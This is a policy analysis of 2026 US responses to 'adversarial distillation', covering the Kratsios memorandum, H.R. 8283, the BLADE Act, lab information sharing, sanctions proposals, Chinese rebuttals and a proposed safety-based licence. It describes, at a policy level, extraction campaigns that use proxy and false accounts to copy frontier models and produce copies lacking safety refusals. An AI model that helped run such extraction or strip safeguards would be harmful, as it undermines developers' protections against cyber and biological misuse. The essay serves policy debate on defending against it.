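On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, sent federal departments a memorandum on "adversarial distillation". He wrote that foreign entities, mainly based in China, were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to distil American frontier models on an industrial scale. Defense One (2026) notes that he named no company.

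Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* sets out four promises Kratsios made. The government would tell American AI companies what it knew about the distillers, help the companies coordinate their defences, develop best practices with them, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. He left any punishment undecided, perhaps because of the timing. The Next Web points out that Trump planned to meet Xi Jinping three weeks later. The State Department was blunter in private. The day after Kratsios made his promises, it reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and it sent Beijing a formal message.

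Asia Times quotes Kratsios as writing that the copies "do not replicate the full performance of the original". He complained, however, that they "appear to perform comparably" on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes this as undermining the American market. Kratsios was describing a commercial injury, since a buyer who compares only scores and prices may well choose the copy.

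He also made a safety argument, writing that distillation allows foreign actors to "deliberately strip security protocols" and to undo mechanisms that keep models "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". The word "deliberately" goes beyond the public evidence, since a copy can lack refusals without anyone having removed them. The labs' safety argument is about cyberattacks and biological weapons, not political neutrality.

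*White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that by July a senior White House official had accused Moonshot by name of covertly distilling Fable to build Kimi K3. The three security agencies issued their advisory in September.

### What Congress would punish

Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, both Michigan Republicans, introduced H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, on 15 April. The bill defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorized extraction of a closed-source model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The distiller must also have bypassed access controls, used false or unauthorized credentials, or broken terms that specifically forbid training on the outputs.

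The bill would therefore give the labs' private contracts a role in public law. Suppose a lab in Toronto opens an OpenAI account in its own name, pays its bills and trains a competing chatbot on the answers. It has deceived nobody, but the bill would classify the training as an attack because OpenAI's terms forbid it. If OpenAI dropped the clause or gave permission, the same training would be lawful.

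The bill is aimed at "countries of concern", chiefly China and Russia, but it could also apply to the Toronto lab. The sponsors' definition of an "entity of concern" includes any foreign person who carries out an extraction attack, wherever that person is. American rivals are exempt, so xAI could distil OpenAI's models, as Musk has admitted it did, without coming under the bill. The bill also protects only models with American owners, so it would not stop an American company from distilling Alibaba's hosted models.

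The definition doesn't depend on whether the copy has safeguards. A Chinese lab whose copy refused every dangerous request would be as liable as one that had added no refusals, and a company with OpenAI's permission wouldn't be liable even if it was careless. In the bill's opening findings, the sponsors mention national security, intellectual property and economic competitiveness, but not copies without safeguards. When Huizenga announced the bill, he did connect it with danger by citing the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos.

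Under the bill, the government would have 180 days to identify attackers and the resellers that help them, and would publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". A committee of agencies would vote on adding companies to the Entity List, which would require American exporters to get a licence to supply them. The President could also choose to block their property in the United States. Read literally, the bill limits the committee's vote to attacks that take place after the first assessment, so the campaigns that prompted the bill would not be covered. The President could still impose sanctions for those.

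The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to none, according to The Lobby's bill-tracking page, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). In June, Huizenga offered the act as an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), apparently to attach it to the annual defence bill. He kept the definition but gave the Commerce Department the tasks that the original bill had given the State Department. The act had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen's student article *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) urged Congress to pass it.

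On 5 August, Senators Bill Hagerty, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, or BLADE Act. Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026) reports that, under the bill, the government would publish a list of foreign entities that distil American models. The Commerce Department would then impose export controls on them, and the Treasury would impose financial sanctions. This seems stricter than the House bill, which leaves sanctions to the President's discretion.

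The BLADE Act's stated purpose is to stop "foreign adversaries" from extracting features of closed-source American models, so it too seems to exempt American rivals. That purpose does not include ensuring that copied models keep their safeguards. In his office's announcement, Kim argued that the bill protects "both our competitive edge against China and our national security".

The AI Cyber Defense Act, a House bill from October sponsored by Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides, would task the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) with defining distillation attacks and writing voluntary standards for preventing them. It contains no penalties. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* notes that the bill sets no deadline for developing the standards.

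The sponsors gave different reasons. Harrigan told Johnson (2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*) that China could stay six to 12 months behind for 5 to 10% of what American companies spend. That would be a 10- to 20-fold saving, well above Anson Ho's estimate of what distillation saves in computing power. Whitesides said that each month of delay to China was "a month we gain to build the safeguards this technology needs". His argument is about safety, but it depends on the United States keeping its lead and would apply even if the Chinese copies had excellent safeguards.

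### Information sharing among the labs

In early April 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information about distillers through the Frontier Model Forum, which they had founded with Microsoft in 2023. According to CNAS, this helps because a distiller can split its requests for the same model among OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud and Amazon's cloud, so that each company sees only a fragment of the campaign. Amazon also promises customers that it does not share their prompts and answers with the model's developer, which makes it harder for a lab to look for distillers on Amazon's cloud.

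The labs share less information about distillation than they could because they are unsure what competition law allows. Competitors may break the law by exchanging information that helps them coordinate prices or shut out a rival. The Law Reform Institute, which advocates sanctions on distillers, has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for guidance like their 2014 statement on cybersecurity, in which they concluded that sharing technical information about threats should not normally cause antitrust problems. According to Just Security, narrow sharing about distillation is probably already lawful, but cautious company lawyers are likely to restrict it until the agencies confirm this.

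CNAS raises a separate problem, which is that the Stored Communications Act limits what a provider may disclose about its customers. CNAS suggests that labs exchange hashes of suspicious prompts. A hash is a short code computed from a text, so two labs can discover that they received the same prompt without showing it to each other. But changing one word normally changes the whole code, and Anthropic has described distillers who send many variations of a prompt, so payment details and network addresses may be more useful.

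How the labs use shared information matters more for competition than the sharing itself. If OpenAI tells Anthropic that a payment card belongs to a network of false accounts, both can stop a fraud. If they agree not to supply a particular start-up, it could lose access to several leading models at once, however good its safeguards are. American law generally treats a joint refusal to deal more harshly than separate ones. The Supreme Court's 1978 rejection of the engineers' safety defence also concerned an agreement among competitors, so it would be much more relevant to such a pact than to each lab's own terms of service.

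### What the labs asked for

OpenAI asked the government to share intelligence and help develop best practices, and Kratsios promised both in April. In its June letter to senators, Anthropic also asked for penalties and tighter chip controls. The labs had both commercial and safety concerns from the start. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, a Bloomberg report, describes their fear of "less safe imitation versions" that could undercut them on price and take their customers.

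Sanctions would give the labs a means of enforcement that their contracts don't, because they can cut a Chinese company off from American suppliers and banks, at public expense.

Sanctions could also remove competing products from the American market. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot on their cloud platforms. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* warns that blocking sanctions would affect hosting and payments, and raise hard questions for American companies that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. Cursor, for example, built its coding model Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If customers had to stop using Chinese models, some would presumably turn to OpenAI or Anthropic, regardless of how much distillation had contributed to the Chinese models.

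Cloud companies have less reason to welcome this, because they earn money from both sides and would have to screen customers. Industry groups have already complained about the burden H.R. 8283 would place on them.

### The case for acting anyway

Just Security and CNAS argue that the government has its own reasons to act, even if the labs also have commercial ones. Just Security adds that the labs' own use of copyrighted material doesn't remove the government's interest in keeping American capabilities from the Chinese army.

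The evidence of military use is substantial. Just Security cites dozens of Chinese army procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. It also cites a study of nearly 3,000 AI-related contracts that found regular routes from commercial labs to the military. CNAS reports that some reseller traffic passes over the networks of China Telecom and China Unicom, which Chinese law requires to cooperate with the security services. The Chinese government could therefore learn what the resellers' customers ask Claude and what it answers.

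But the contracts show only that the army uses DeepSeek's models, not that the useful parts of those models came from American ones. The army can also use other models. In 2024, Reuters reported that researchers with links to the Chinese army had built a military tool on Meta's Llama, which anyone can download. Restricting distillation reduces the army's capabilities only to the extent that distillation makes Chinese models better than the alternatives.

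The argument about export controls is stronger. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China to preserve its lead in computing power. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve estimate that the United States controls about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China about 14%, an advantage of roughly five to one. If distillation cuts the computing power a follower needs severalfold, it could offset much of this advantage for the skills being distilled. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, endorsed H.R. 8283 partly because the bill would close this "loophole".

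Chinese companies would still need chips to run their models for millions of users. The government's policy is also hard to reconcile with the argument. In January 2026, the Trump administration made it easier for Chinese commercial buyers to obtain some advanced Nvidia and AMD chips by replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review.

Just Security proposes penalties that increase in steps, to give distillers a reason to stop. The government would start by putting DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List. If that failed, the President would sanction individual staff and resellers and bar American cloud companies from selling the labs computing power for training. Full blocking sanctions on the labs would come last. CNAS would apply the heaviest sanctions to resellers first, since many distillers depend on them.

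The Entity List is seriously limited as a penalty for distillation because it might not bar American companies from serving a listed lab. CNAS explains that the Commerce Department does not treat a model's answers through an API as a controlled export. It therefore also wants Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department regulate such access. Zhipu has been on the Entity List since January 2025, but Anthropic says it still distilled Claude in June 2026.

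### China's replies

China's Ministry of Commerce denied in July that Chinese companies had distilled American models, and China called the September accusations "groundless". It has also threatened countermeasures. Just Security expects retaliation against the American labs themselves to do little, because they sell almost nothing in China. It expects controls on critical minerals to be more damaging, because the United States has small reserves and little capacity to separate heavy rare earths.

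A fuller reply came from academics at Fudan University, whose *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) accuses American labs and officials of a double standard. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley built the chatbots Alpaca and Vicuna from GPT outputs without being accused of theft. The paper attributes the campaign against distillation to the labs' fear for their "competitive moat".

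Fudan's example of Americans doing the same to China is less convincing. The analysis describes Cursor's use of Kimi K2.5 as distillation, but Cursor was further training a model that Moonshot had published for anyone to download. The analysis also doesn't address the claim about false accounts, which the Stanford and Berkeley researchers didn't need.

Its technical argument has more merit. Distillation cannot transfer a model's architecture, and DeepSeek developed its published methods for handling long texts and reducing running costs itself. But the analysis also predicts that American restrictions may suddenly raise Chinese labs' costs late in training and leave them short of high-quality synthetic data. This would happen only if the labs relied to some extent on American models' outputs, as the American government claims. In the longer term, it predicts that the restrictions will push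 Chinese developers to innovate faster. If so, the United States might lose some of its lead, though there is no evidence for this so far.

The Fudan analysis concludes that Washington is using security as a justification for excluding competitors. That conclusion fits H.R. 8283 better than it fits US policy as a whole. The bill does not address safeguards and exempts American distillers, which is consistent with a commercial motive, but a government that feared the Chinese army would also write a law aimed at foreigners.

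### Objections from American critics

Some Americans who accept that foreign distillation is a threat still object to the House bill. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) argues that federal sanctions should not depend on private terms of service, which vary between companies, change often and forbid many harmless activities. It proposes that Congress target intentional account fraud combined with systematic extraction, which would cover the campaigns Anthropic describes but exempt the Toronto lab.

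Critics also want better evidence before the government accuses anyone. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese article on the bill's problems, reports a proposal that the government publish a summary of the evidence for each name on the list. The bill instead forbids officials to publish confidential information from the labs without the labs' permission. A bare list of attackers would be much harder to check than the agencies' September advisory, which contained wrong dates that outsiders could correct because it named models and periods.

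The same article reports calls for explicit protection of open-source development and safety research. Without it, the bill could discourage work like the chemistry experiment by Kaunismaa and colleagues, which supports the labs' own argument. A university group in Germany that repeated the experiment by training a model on Claude's answers without Anthropic's permission would meet the bill's definition of an attacker. The government would probably never list the group, but a university lawyer might still advise against the project.

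### A rule aimed at safety alone

CNAS notes that the Frontier Model Forum describes adversarial distillation as extraction that transfers a model's capabilities without its safety measures. That definition was available to Congress, but Huizenga and Moolenaar left out the part about safety measures.

A rule based on the missing safeguards could license a developer to train on a frontier model's outputs if an independent tester found that the developer's finished model had safeguards comparable to the original's. In CAISI's 2025 jailbreak test, for example, the American models would have met a 10% limit on compliance with malicious requests, but DeepSeek's R1-0528 would have exceeded it. The tester would also have to check the developer's classifiers and account controls.

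Open-weight models would need a stricter condition, since anyone who downloads one can remove its refusals. The tester would have to judge such a model as if it had no refusals, and forbid its release if its cyber or biological capabilities were too dangerous. To be consistent, the government would apply this condition to American open-weight models too, whether or not their developers had distilled anything.

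The licence would not address the military argument, which does not depend on safeguards, but the government could exclude companies under hostile governments and still offer licences to American and allied developers. The licence also would not stop distillers who use false accounts, since they would not apply for one. It would mainly affect careful rivals. For example, a start-up in California with strong safeguards cannot now train a general chatbot on Claude's outputs unless Anthropic agrees. With a licence it could, perhaps in return for a royalty that helped Anthropic recover its training costs.

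Neither the bills' sponsors nor their American critics seem to have proposed such a licence. The Center for Data Innovation's test of fraud would not apply to an honest but careless distiller. Just Security's proposed safety exception would let companies on the Entity List take part in discussions about AI risk, but would not let them distil. The AI Cyber Defense Act leaves more room for one, because it would require NIST to define a distillation attack, and NIST could include missing safeguards in the definition.
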